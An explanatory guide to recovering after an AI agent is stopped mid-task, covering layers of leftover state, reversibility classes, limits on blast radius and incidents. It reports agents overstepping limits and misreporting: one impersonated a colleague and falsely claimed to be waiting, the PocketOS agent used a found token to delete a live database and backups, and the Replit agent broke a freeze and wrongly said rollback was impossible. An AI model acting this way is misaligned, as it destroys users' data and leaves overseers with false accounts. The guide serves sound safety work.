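# Recovering when an AI agent has to be stopped mid-task

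## What a stopped agent leaves behind

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, together with the software that runs it. People give agents jobs that last minutes or hours, such as repairing a program, cleaning up a database or paying bills. As it works, the agent changes files, records, bank balances and what other people know. Sometimes the person in charge has to pull the agent, which means stopping it before it finishes because its behaviour is no longer trustworthy. That leaves them with a job that is half finished and partly wrong. Recovery means finding out what the agent changed, fixing what went wrong and finishing the job some other way.

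The harness is the software around the model. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The harness sends the model a block of text, called the context, which contains the instructions, the agent's earlier actions and their results. The model replies with more text. If the reply contains a tool call, which is a request to run a command or use an outside service, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. Every change the model makes in the world goes through the harness as a tool call, so the operator can record, limit or block it there. A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from its start until it finishes or is stopped.

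Stopping an agent does not undo its external effects, which are the changes it has made to systems or to people's knowledge beyond its own files and memory. A long run may have only a few. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes a run at a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find a code repository. The agent had administrator rights in the company chat. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run took 22 minutes and 98 actions, but only the renaming and the misdirected message had external effects.

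Stopping an agent differs from closing a program because the agent's actions can have effects outside it that remain after it stops. A word processor that quits unexpectedly loses some unsaved text, but nearly everything it was doing was inside the program. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collects 695 public incidents involving deployed AI agents, and the cases get harder to stop as the agents do more by themselves. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love to a journalist, the journalist could close the window. At an Australian telecommunications firm, a bot kept sending out field technicians in error while staff tried to halt it, and halting it did not call back the technicians already on the road. Another agent, trying out a booking system, removed a stranger from a waitlist and could not restore the person's place.

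The stop can also fail or come too late. A director at Meta sent repeated stop commands from her phone to an assistant built on the OpenClaw harness, but it kept deleting her email. By the time she reached her computer and killed the process, more than 200 messages were permanently gone. A coding agent at the company PocketOS deleted a production database and its backups in about nine seconds. These cases were reported publicly, so they illustrate the kinds of trouble that occur but not how often.

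### Four layers of state

A stopped agent leaves effects behind in four places. Different parties control these places, so some can be restored more fully than others.

The innermost layer is the agent's memory and plan, which include the conversation so far, its notes, and its completed and pending steps. The operator owns all of this and can save it as a checkpoint, a stored state the agent can return to. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds that one common class of checkpoint covers this layer but leaves out the agent's files and running programs. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep state between sessions, also includes permissions, open commitments and triggers for later actions in this layer. An agent of that sort may therefore leave a scheduled action behind when it is stopped.

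A stopped agent also leaves behind a workspace, meaning the files and processes on the machine where it runs its commands. The workspace is often a sandbox, an environment that isolates those commands from everything else. Software can restore the files here exactly. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves the workspace directory at every step, in a store outside that directory. Going back to an earlier step deletes the files the agent has created since then, reverses its edits and restores what it deleted. This guarantee applies only inside that directory. Guo and colleagues also point out that restoring files does not restore the processes that were using them.

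The third layer is external systems, such as databases, payment services, calendars and mail servers. Someone else usually runs them, and the agent can use only the operations they offer, which may not include a snapshot or an undo. When they don't, rollback (restoring a saved earlier state) isn't possible, and recovery requires compensation, a new action that offsets the old one, such as refunding a charge.

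The last layer is what other people have seen or done. An email that its recipient has read "can't be unread", as Vanlightly writes in *Remediation*, an essay on cleaning up after agents. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) makes the same point about public messages, which readers may remember after the sender deletes them. People also act on what they read, for example by shipping goods or cancelling plans. The remedies available are further actions towards the same people. University of Washington lecture notes on undo give the example of a university that offered free credit monitoring after a data breach, which made the consequences easier to bear but did not undo the leak.

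Existing tools handle the inner layers far better than the outer ones, but they are uncommon even for the inner layers. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, only 27 offer a rollback mechanism.

Restoring only one layer can also create a new fault. Guo and colleagues give the example of an agent that corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report of its corrections. If only the report is restored to its earlier version, it no longer matches the database. Similarly, if the agent's memory is restored to a point before a payment, the agent has no record of having paid. Wu and colleagues describe how LangGraph, a widely used agent framework, re-executes every step after the chosen checkpoint, including tool calls. If one of those steps was a payment, the agent may pay the supplier twice.

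### What there is to pull

"Stop the agent" can mean several things. Ending a run stops one execution of one task and doesn't affect anything else, including other runs with the same fault. Revoking a credential (a password, key or access token) cuts off every process that relies on it. An operator may need to do both. Anthropic's engineering article *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that an attacker who obtains an agent's tokens can use them to start new, unrestricted sessions. Killing the original run would not end those sessions. A run that has lost its credential can still continue any work that doesn't require one.

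Withdrawing a model version affects every run that uses it, which makes sense when the model itself causes the behaviour. Anthropic reports a mild example in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks early as it neared its context limit, while Claude Opus 4.5 in the same harness did not. Many failures have other causes, though. Wang, Zhu and colleagues argue that the same model on the same task fails differently depending on how much it does between points of human involvement, so a new model in the same arrangement may fail again.

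The least selective option is to stop a whole fleet, meaning all the agents an organisation runs or all those doing one kind of work. The design company Figma did something similar when its Make Design tool kept reproducing Apple's Weather app. It had no narrower control, so it switched the feature off for everyone. Stopping a fleet also ends work that was going well, and people or simpler systems must take over all the fleet's work at once.

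### Crash recovery and misbehaviour recovery

Most systems for restarting agents assume a crash, such as a machine failure or a dropped connection. They assume the plan was sound and the agent should pick up where it stopped. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes an older design in which the agent and its working environment shared one container, an isolated software package, so the run was lost if the container failed. The newer design keeps a log outside the harness that records every event. If the harness fails, a new one reads the log and continues from the last event.

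Restoring an agent from its log is the wrong response when its plan failed, because the restore brings back the fault. Wang, Wen and colleagues examined 95 failed runs, using a language model with a written protocol to judge whether returning the agent's own state to just before the first error would have been enough. It would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so a restored agent would repeat it. The exact split deserves little weight, because no human checked the model's consistency and 92 of the runs touched no shared or outside system. The share that a restore could fix is probably smaller for agents that move money, because their external effects would also need repair.

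Database engineers dealt with the same distinction long before agents existed. A transaction is a group of changes that a database carries out completely or not at all. Crash recovery preserves this guarantee by discarding unfinished transactions and keeping committed ones, but it doesn't check whether a committed change was right. Lomet, Vagena and Barga (2006), in *Recovery from "Bad" User Transactions*, give the example of crediting the wrong amount to a bank account, which the database will store as durably as the correct amount. Every later transaction that reads the wrong figure may then write more wrong data. Returning the whole database to the moment before the mistake removes the bad data but, as Liu, Ammann and Jajodia (2000) observe in *Rewriting histories*, also destroys the good work done since. Recovery from misbehaviour therefore has to be selective, which makes it slower and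 more dependent on records than a restart.

Another difficulty is deciding who should carry out the recovery. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats it as a task for the agent, which should drop its original goal and plan a route from the harmful state to a safe one. Vanlightly doubts that an agent in this position can do this well. His main case is Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent that did not notice that its command to create a folder had failed. It moved a user's files one by one into the nonexistent folder, which destroyed them. When asked to reverse this, it searched for the files in a location that had never existed. In another case, a Replit agent deleted a founder's database and told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and got his data back. Two anecdotes do not settle the matter, but they expose a weakness in self-repair, because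 the agent plans the repair from the same mistaken picture of the world that caused the damage.

It is not always obvious which kind of stop has occurred. Anthropic found that in its older design, a harness bug, a lost network packet and a dead container all looked the same from outside. In one set of 58 benchmark runs, Wang, Wen and colleagues found that a content filter had cut off the coordinating model in 26. In 25 of those, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced, so a crash looked like a finished job. When the cause is unclear, it seems safer to assume misbehaviour, because a wrong assumption causes some delay, whereas resuming a faulty plan adds to the damage.

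### Where the methods come from

Most of what is known about this work comes from four older fields. Site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large online services running, contributes alerts, on-call duty, rehearsed procedures and an acceptance that operators make mistakes. *Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes an email store whose operators could reverse their own errors. Database research contributes transactions, logs and methods for tracing which later work depended on a bad change.

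Sandboxing, which comes from computer security, provides isolation and checkpoints. Security researchers have also studied how to repair a computer after a break-in, which resembles repair after an agent's bad run. *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*, by Kim, Wang and colleagues, describes RETRO, a system that undoes an intruder's changes to a computer while preserving what its legitimate users did.

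Human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, applies to whoever takes over a stopped agent's task. Brown and Patterson note in *Rewind, Repair, Replay* that automation leaves people with the most obscure problems, where they are most likely to make mistakes, and takes away the daily contact with the system that would have kept them in practice.

### The invoice example

As a hypothetical example, a company has an agent pay 1,200 supplier invoices overnight. The agent handles one every 30 seconds, or 120 an hour. For each invoice, it updates the supplier's record, queues a payment at the bank and emails the supplier. The bank releases queued payments on the hour. At 21:30, the agent begins working from a corrupted supplier list.

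| Time | Invoices done | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 20:00 | 0 | The run starts |
| 21:30 | 180 | The agent starts using the corrupted list |
| 22:00 | 240 | The bank releases the first 60 suspect payments |
| 23:00 | 360 | The bank releases 120 more |
| 23:30 | 420 | An alert reaches the person on duty |
| 23:40 | 440 | The stop takes effect |
| 00:00 | 440 | The bank will release whatever is still in the queue |

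Between 21:30 and 23:40 the agent processed 260 invoices, 39 of them with wrong bank details. Of the resulting payments, 180 have left the bank, 27 of them to wrong accounts. The other 80, including 12 with wrong details, are still in the queue, and the company has twenty minutes to cancel them. The person on duty does not have this breakdown at 23:40. At first all 260 payments are suspect, and the 39 wrong ones look the same as the rest.

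The stopped agent has left something in all four layers. Its memory contains a plan with 440 invoices marked done and 760 remaining, and its workspace contains the corrupted list. External systems hold 260 suspect supplier records and the payments. Emails about payment have reached 260 suppliers, some of whom will wait for money that went to another account. Returning everything to its state at 20:00 would discard the sound work on the first 180 invoices and would not bring back the released payments.

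Restarting from the log would resume at invoice 441. That would be correct if the harness had only crashed at 23:40, but in this case the restart would pay the invoice from the corrupted list.

The payment for invoice 440 has an unknown outcome, meaning that the agent took an action but never learned whether it succeeded. The agent sent the request to the bank and had received no reply when it was stopped. The count of 80 queued payments is correct only if that request arrived. As Wang, Wen and colleagues stress, a missing reply does not show that the request failed. The bank may have accepted the payment and only the reply was lost. Sending the request again could pay the supplier twice, but not sending it could leave the supplier unpaid.

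## Sorting the agent's actions by whether they can be undone

How much the invoice company can undo at 23:40 depends on which kinds of action the agent took. The company could have worked out which kinds are reversible before the run began, because the agent's tools determine what effects it can have. Before deployment, the operator should list those kinds of effect and note what reversing each would take.

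The list of actions should come from the harness's configuration rather than the task description, because an agent may use any tool it has. The agent that renamed itself "Alex Turner" needed to ask one question, but it also had administrator rights. At a workshop run by NIST, the US standards institute, about 140 experts suggested several ways to group agent tools, including by what a tool does, whether it can write to outside resources, and how critical its use is. For recovery, the list also needs to state who can see each change, what would reverse it, who has the authority to do that, and until when.

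Some tools are too general to class in advance. Many agents have a shell, which runs any command they type. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, points out that a command to run a script may be safe or unsafe depending on what the script contains, so its safety check can open the file first. But before deployment, nobody can check a script the agent hasn't written yet. The operator can either class the shell by the worst command it could run with its access, or replace it with narrower tools. A tool that only queues payments to known suppliers is easy to class, unlike a browser logged in to the bank.

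General tools are also spreading fastest. Stein (2026) examined 177,436 publicly available agent tools for the UK AI Security Institute in *How are AI agents used?*. Tools that change something, rather than just read or analyse it, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, mostly because of tools that let an agent operate a computer or browser. Stein estimated use from downloads, so the figures don't show how often agents called these tools.

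### Five classes

The vocabulary used here comes from *Can You Undo It?*, which set out five Reversibility Classes in November 2026.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing | Act freely | Reading an invoice |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the exact prior state | Act, then notify | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
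| R2, compensable | A known further action with a bounded cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Making a booking that has a fixed cancellation fee |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time | Changing who has access to a system |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or make up for the effect | Never act alone | Sending a document to an outsider |

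R1 requires exact restoration, which is a strict standard. There must be a full record of the prior state, the actor must already have the authority to write that state back without anyone's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. For example, a change to a supplier's bank details is not R1 if the audit log contains the old details but the agent's account has no right to re-enter them. Even a harmless leftover rules out R1. When the researchers created a certain kind of table in a SQLite database and then deleted it, an empty internal table remained, which made the action R2.

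A class describes what happens when the call works as requested, so it does not cover malfunctions. A call with several effects takes the class of its worst effect, and an unclassed call counts as R4. An operator who forgets to class a tool therefore gets unnecessary approval requests instead of unnoticed damage.

How to classify messages is more debatable. Deliberately sending content to an outsider is R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message afterwards. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses four classes and calls a sent email compensable, because the sender can send a correction. Each classification seems right for some emails. A correction largely repairs an email that wrongly tells a supplier it has been paid, provided the supplier hasn't relied on it yet, but it can't undo the disclosure of another supplier's bank details. If the agent writes its own emails,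 the operator has to assume that a correction won't repair the harm.

### Why one tool can belong to several classes

A tool's class can depend on its arguments, the details the agent supplies when it calls the tool. For example, a file editor with a preview option changes nothing in preview mode but overwrites the file otherwise. The scheme therefore gives each tool a default class and an ordered list of exceptions, and applies the first exception that matches. Each exception has to describe a form of the call known to be harmless, because a call can do harm without containing a dangerous word. A database query that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can call a function that writes. Even careful reviewers miss ways that a tool can write data. An AI assistant rated one browser search tool R0 because it overlooked an option that saves the results to a file.

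Whether an action can be undone also depends on the surrounding software, so "close tab" has no single correct class. The researchers typed drafts into web forms, closed the tab and reopened it with the browser's own restore command. Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a plain text box but Safari did not, and none of the three restored text in a rich editor.

An action's class can change after the call has finished, as time passes or other people see the result. An edit to a shared page can be undone until an outsider reads it, and a cancellation carries little penalty until the deadline passes. The class can also depend on what the agent did earlier. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes an agent that reads confidential material and then sends something outside the company. Each step may be permissible alone,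 but together they amount to a leak. The software published with the Reversibility Classes has a session guard for this. Once a run has read any data, the guard treats every call that could send data out as R4, unless all the call's destinations are on an approved list.

### Classing the invoice agent

The invoice agent takes three actions for each invoice. Updating the supplier's record is R1 if the company saves the old version first, the agent's account can restore it, and nobody outside the company sees or uses the record. Without the saved version, the update is probably R3, because someone would have to ask the supplier for the correct details.

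Queuing a payment is R2 until the bank releases it on the hour. The company can easily cancel the payment before then, but the bank has already received the instruction, so cancelling doesn't exactly restore the earlier state. Once released, the payment is R3. A shop that overcharges a customer can refund the money because it still holds it, but whether the invoice company gets its money back depends on the bank and the recipient. If the recipient has emptied the account and disappeared, the payment is R4. Zhai and colleagues treat every settled payment as irreversible.

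At 22:00, 60 of the agent's suspect payments move from R2 to R3 because the company can no longer cancel them, even though the agent does nothing special at that time. The company had 29 minutes to cancel a payment queued at 21:31, but only one minute for a payment queued at 21:59. The list should show the class that will apply when somebody is likely to notice a mistake. Here the alert came two hours after the first error, and no payment waits longer than one hour, so the company should list payments as R3.

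The third action, emailing the supplier, is R4. Following the suggested policies literally would mean that someone has to approve a payment every 30 seconds for ten hours, and that the agent can't send any of its 1,200 emails alone. It would be more workable for the agent to prepare payments and emails overnight as drafts, which the company can delete, and for a person to check and release them in the morning. The general reason for moving irreversible steps to the end of a job, according to Zhai and colleagues, is that a different workflow can make a completed action easier to undo, while a better model can't. Coding agents often work in roughly this order already. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of almost two million tool calls from real coding sessions, the last calls before an agent reports back are most often Git commands that commit the work or push it to a shared copy.

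### How far to trust the labels

Operators can start with the registry that comes with *Can You Undo It?*, which classifies 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the most common open standard for connecting agents to tools. It puts 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. Of the 203 tools outside R0, it classifies 57% as irreversible and only 49 as restorable or compensable. The registry counts the tools available and doesn't measure how much agents use them.

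MCP tools can also carry their own labels. Model Context Protocol (2026), the standard's blog, explains that a tool's author can state whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches outside systems. If a tool has no labels, the standard assumes that it can make destructive changes, is unsafe to repeat, and reaches outside systems. A server can falsely label a tool that deletes files as read-only, so software must not rely on the labels unless they come from a trusted source.

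None of these labels shows whether an action can be reversed. To compare the labels with the registry, the researchers translated them into its classes. A read-only tool became R0, and any other tool that reaches outside systems became R4. The remaining tools became R3 if destructive and R1 if not. The translated classes differed from the registry's for 118 of the 481 tools the researchers could compare. They were stricter for 85 and laxer for 33. No combination of labels translates to R2, because the standard has no way to express compensation. An operator who required approval for R2 and above, and relied on the built-in labels, would skip approval for 20 tools that need it according to the registry and require it for 41 that don't.

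However, the error may be in the registry. Its labels are drafts written with AI help, and the only check on them so far is weak. One of the paper's two authors rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI's proposals in batches, and agreed with the registry on 75. Of the other ratings, 67 were higher and six were lower. Most of the disagreement was over tools that the registry places between R0 and R4. The author confirmed only 17 of those 80 labels, including one of the 31 "restorable" labels, compared with 58 of the 68 labels at R0 or R4.

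That pattern suggests using the registry's R0 and R4 labels as a reasonable first draft and treating every R1 label as unproven until someone has carried out the action on a test system and reversed it. In the researchers' own trials, the documented way to undo a Git commit, which the registry lists as R1, lost the record of an unfinished merge. In their file-recovery experiments, restoring a saved copy also erased work that others had done since it was saved.

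### What approval by class costs

A harness can use the classes to decide when to pause and ask a person. To estimate the effect, the researchers replayed 2,158 recorded runs from two public benchmarks and counted the calls at which each policy would have paused. All the runs used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. In 1,209 runs the agent did ordinary tasks, and in the other 949 someone had planted malicious instructions in the material it read. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and in 29 of those the researchers could link it to a particular action.

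| Policy | Attack actions paused, of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 ordinary runs | Successful ordinary runs with no request, of 770 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 | 312 |
| Ask before every write | 18 | 1,895 | 118 |
| Reversibility Classes with session guard | 29 | 1,904 | 119 |

The perfect score in the last row depends on the choice to treat a visit to a web page as a possible way to leak data, which accounts for all 11 additional catches. When the researchers counted such visits as ordinary reading, the classes caught the same 18 actions as the rule about writes.

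The burden on users is clearer than the benefit. Approval requests based on the classes would have interrupted about one call in five in the ordinary runs, and most successful tasks would have needed at least one approval. Sorting actions into five classes would have spared the user almost no requests compared with asking before every write. A replay also can't show whether people would have read the requests before agreeing. IMDA, Singapore's regulator for digital media and communications, recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also recommends regular audits of that oversight, because people come to trust automated systems too readily.

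Sorting actions is useful mainly because it shows the operator what to prepare. An R1 entry requires a saved copy, an R2 entry a tested cancellation, and an R3 entry the name of someone to call.

### Finding the undo before allowing the action

Classifying an action as reversible relies on someone's earlier judgement that it can be undone. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a system that looks for a way to undo each change when the agent proposes it, and blocks the change if it can't find one.

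A person writes a table for the domain, stating which tool reverses which, under what conditions and at what loss. When the agent proposes a call, POLAR checks this table against the current records and builds a sequence of steps that would reverse the call. Each step gets a score between 0 and 1. An exact reversal scores *w*, the table author's confidence in the entry. A compensation scores *w* × (1 − *loss*), where *loss* represents something like a cancellation fee. An action that permanently uses up a resource or has an effect outside the system scores 0. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the call if that score is below 0.80. With a confidence of 0.95, a compensation that loses 10% scores 0.855 and passes, while one that loses 20% scores 0.76 and fails.

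Kang and colleagues tested this with six fairly small models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Task scores improved in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. On the airline tasks, the four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points (out of 1), while the two stronger ones scored lower than before. Five of the six models did worse on the shop tasks, where gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.46 to 0.21 as POLAR repeatedly blocked returns and exchanges, which customers may well have asked for.

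The airline gains may not come from the search for an undo. In a separate comparison, Kang and colleagues restricted POLAR to exact reversals. The airline table contains no exact reversals, so this version blocked nearly every change, yet it improved the score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. The scores also measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, and POLAR never carries out the undo it finds. The undo sequence may be POLAR's most useful output for recovery. If the harness stored it with each approved call, the person cleaning up later would start with a draft of the repair.

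### How often agents do something irreversible

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the best available estimate of how many agent actions are irreversible. It sampled 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public interface and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible. A typical example was sending an email to a customer. About 80% of the calls came from agents with some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way.

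This is far below the 21% of registry tools in R4, partly because the registry counts each tool once, no matter how rarely agents use it. Nearly half of the sampled calls were software engineering, where most changes are to files, and sampling by call gives extra weight to long coding jobs. Claude labelled each call on its own, without seeing what happened afterwards, and could not always tell a test from real work. The data end in early 2026, and Anthropic expected agents to spread into higher-stakes fields.

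Even if only 0.8% of calls are irreversible, a run of 100 calls would contain almost one irreversible action on average. Some workflows will have rates far from that average. If the invoice agent makes ten calls per invoice and one of them sends an email, 10% of its calls are irreversible, or 1,200 a night.

Operators should therefore do the count for their own workflow. Zhai and colleagues propose a ratio that operators can calculate before a run starts, the share of available tools that are either harmless or exactly reversible. With two tools for reading, one for updating records, one for payments and one for email, the invoice agent scores 3 out of 5. But giving the agent five more reading tools would raise its score to 8 out of 10, even if it still sent suppliers just as many emails. Counting the expected calls of each class per run avoids this problem.

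### Reversible actions can still do harm

*Can You Undo It?* offers its classes for use alongside judgements of severity, in answer to the natural objection that what matters is how much damage an action does. The paper accepts that a compensable action can cause serious harm before anyone compensates for it.

Claude also rated groups of similar calls in Anthropic's data for risk on a scale from 1 to 10, and risk sometimes diverged widely from reversibility. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4, among the highest averages, although reading a record changes nothing and would normally be R0. Sending reminders to people attending a meeting scored 1.7, although nobody can unsend a reminder. A policy based only on reversibility would let the agent open the medical records but not send the reminders.

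The list of tools therefore needs a separate column for severity, and a bad entry in either column should require approval. IMDA's wording, "high-stakes or irreversible", has the same effect. Severity also depends on how long a wrong state lasts. If the invoice agent marks a small supplier as "do not pay", one click restores the earlier setting, but if nobody makes that click for three weeks, the supplier may be unable to pay its own staff.

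## Limiting what one run can damage

From a list of classed actions, an operator can see how bad one wrong action could be. How many wrong actions happen before a stop depends on how fast the agent works and how long people take to notice and halt it. As a rough sum:

*damage before the stop ≈ action rate × (detection time + stopping time) × harm per action*

The two times add up to the exposure window, the period from the first wrong action to the moment when no further action can take effect. The invoice agent processed 120 invoices an hour for 2 hours 10 minutes, which produced the 260 suspect invoices. If payments average $1,000, the 39 wrong ones total $39,000, or $150 for each invoice processed in the window. An instant stop would have reduced the number of suspect invoices by only 20, while an alert one hour earlier would have reduced it by 120.

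The formula assumes a steady pace and similar actions, but real runs can vary in both. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At that speed, someone who took ten seconds to react would lose more than 4,000 files. A single call can also do all the damage, in which case only the harm per action matters.

A run can only damage what it can reach. Its blast radius is everything it could damage with the access, speed and time it has. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) attributes an agent's reach to its credentials, file permissions, network routes and tools, and to any service that will act on its behalf. A warning in the prompt doesn't remove any of this access.

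| Limit | What it mainly reduces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow credentials | Harm per action | Refusals of legitimate work |
| Short-lived credentials | Exposure window | Renewals, and jobs cut off midway |
| Separate test system, sandbox or working copy | Harm per action | A second system to maintain, and checks before merging |
| Rate cap | Action rate | Slower runs |
| Value cap | Total harm between two checks | Pauses for approval |
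| Staged rollout | Number of cases exposed at once | Slower adoption |
| Delayed release | Harm per action | Later results |

Six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States have advised organisations to accept drawbacks like these. Their joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), was announced on 1 May (CISA, 2026). It recommends "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices and standards mature. It also advises using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which probably rules out paying 1,200 suppliers overnight. The guidance is based on expert judgement and invented scenarios, and does not measure how much each limit helps. Most of the evidence for the limits comes from things that went wrong.

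### PocketOS: one call, nine seconds

PocketOS makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings and payments. Its founder described the incident in a post on X (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*). An agent running in Cursor on Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine job in the staging environment, which is kept separate for testing. It ran into a mismatched credential and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. It searched for a key, found an access token in an unrelated file, and deleted the volume with one command. The volume held the live database, and the backups were deleted with it.

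Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, but the damage had taken nine seconds. When he asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. No one disputes which command the agent ran, but an explanation a model gives afterwards is weak evidence of why it acted.

The deletion more likely happened on Friday 24 April than on Saturday 25 April. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, gives the Saturday date, but Crane wrote in a post published that day that the deletion had happened the previous afternoon.

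The accounts differ more on how much data was recovered. When Crane wrote his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything. He had restored a three-month-old backup and was helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Several later accounts report no further recovery. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) still gave the old backup as the final outcome on 4 May, and an AI-generated entry in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* records "significant data loss".

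Railway recovered the data about two days after the deletion. Crane announced this himself, on the Sunday according to Leib. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as "apparently in full". In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the customer is running again with all its data. Nobody independent has checked this, but Crane had just attacked Railway in public and had little reason to flatter it.

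Railway keeps disaster backups at another site in addition to the backups that customers schedule. Abdelwahab does not say which kind the company used, but he explains that the deletion made the backups look unavailable on screen. Railway's chief executive told ABC News that the restore took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in touch. A Railway employee told Chandler that much of the earlier delay arose because a support engineer thought someone else was handling the request.

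A copy is useful for recovery only if the same mistake can't destroy it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes the agent's identity as the boundary that failed, because one credential worked on both the database and its backups. Storing the backups on a different disk would not have helped if the same credential could delete them there. The principle also applies when people or providers make the mistake. In 2024 Google Cloud deleted the systems of an Australian investment fund, and copying data between regions did not protect the fund. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) credits the fund's survival to a backup held with another company.

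### Narrower keys that expire sooner

Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could delete databases. He complained that Railway offered no narrower kind. Abdelwahab replied that it did, but conceded that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. Apart from a login scheme for outside apps, the options he listed limit a token by workspace, project or environment, not by type of operation. Both men may therefore be partly right, since a staging-only token would have protected the live database even if no token for domains alone existed.

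Withholding a credential from an agent also means removing it from every file the agent can read. Nobody at PocketOS issued the token to the agent, which found it on a disk. The case qualifies the argument in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) that an agent can't misuse a credential its operator never issued, however capable the agent becomes.

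Operators can't rely on the agent to choose the weaker tool. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a 544-scenario test in which 6 of 11 models picked a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes several levels at which an operator can restrict an agent: which tools it sees, when it may call them, what details it may supply, how much data comes back, and what it may pass on to a sub-agent. For the invoice agent, the limit on details matters most. If the bank accepted payments only to accounts on a list that the finance department maintains separately, it would refuse the 39 payments with wrong details, unless the corruption had reached that list too.

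Such a rule would also block a supplier that had really changed its bank until somebody confirmed the new account. The same paper recommends measuring these false refusals, the burden on users and the added delay, as well as the attacks prevented. Access can also be too narrow for good decisions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports that, over a year at one organisation, agents with too little visibility reasoned from partial information, while agents with broad permissions turned small mistakes into large ones. This is a single self-report, but it suggests restricting what an agent can change before restricting what it can see, except where the data is confidential.

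An expiry date limits how long a credential can be misused, even if nobody notices the fault. The six agencies recommend credentials that expire when the job ends, and separate ones issued at the moment of a high-impact action. If the token at PocketOS had expired after the work on domains was done, it would not have worked when the agent found it.

For a long job, expiry helps only if renewal involves a real check. If the invoice agent's bank access had expired every hour, and a person had to compare some payments with their invoices before renewing it, a check at 22:00 could have ended the run after 60 suspect invoices. The company would need someone to do this nine times a night. A credential that expires partway through an invoice can also leave the supplier's record updated but no payment in the queue. Revoking access during an incident carries the same risk.

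### Replit: a test that used the live database

A separate test system reduces the harm each action can do, because a wrong command destroys only test data. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, did not have this protection in July 2025. He was building an app by instructing the agent on Replit, an online programming service. The agent ran a database command without permission and wiped the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. This happened on 17 July, according to posts from the next day reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025).

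Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. According to SaaStr, he had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters, but nothing in the platform enforced it. He also had not realised that the version of the app he was testing shared a database with the live version.

The agent then told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function did not cover databases and that it had destroyed every earlier version. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. The Stack notes that Replit's introductory documentation already described rollback as covering database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents, so its statement may have been a confident guess. Many headlines called it a lie. Either way, Lemkin might have believed it and given up. He told Fortune that he would now challenge such an answer. It is safer to get the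 recovery instructions from the provider and test them before the run starts, so that nobody has to ask the agent.

Replit responded by giving each app separate development and live databases and confining the agent to the development database by default. It also announced a mode in which the agent can only plan. SaaStr welcomed both changes but doubted that they would enforce a freeze.

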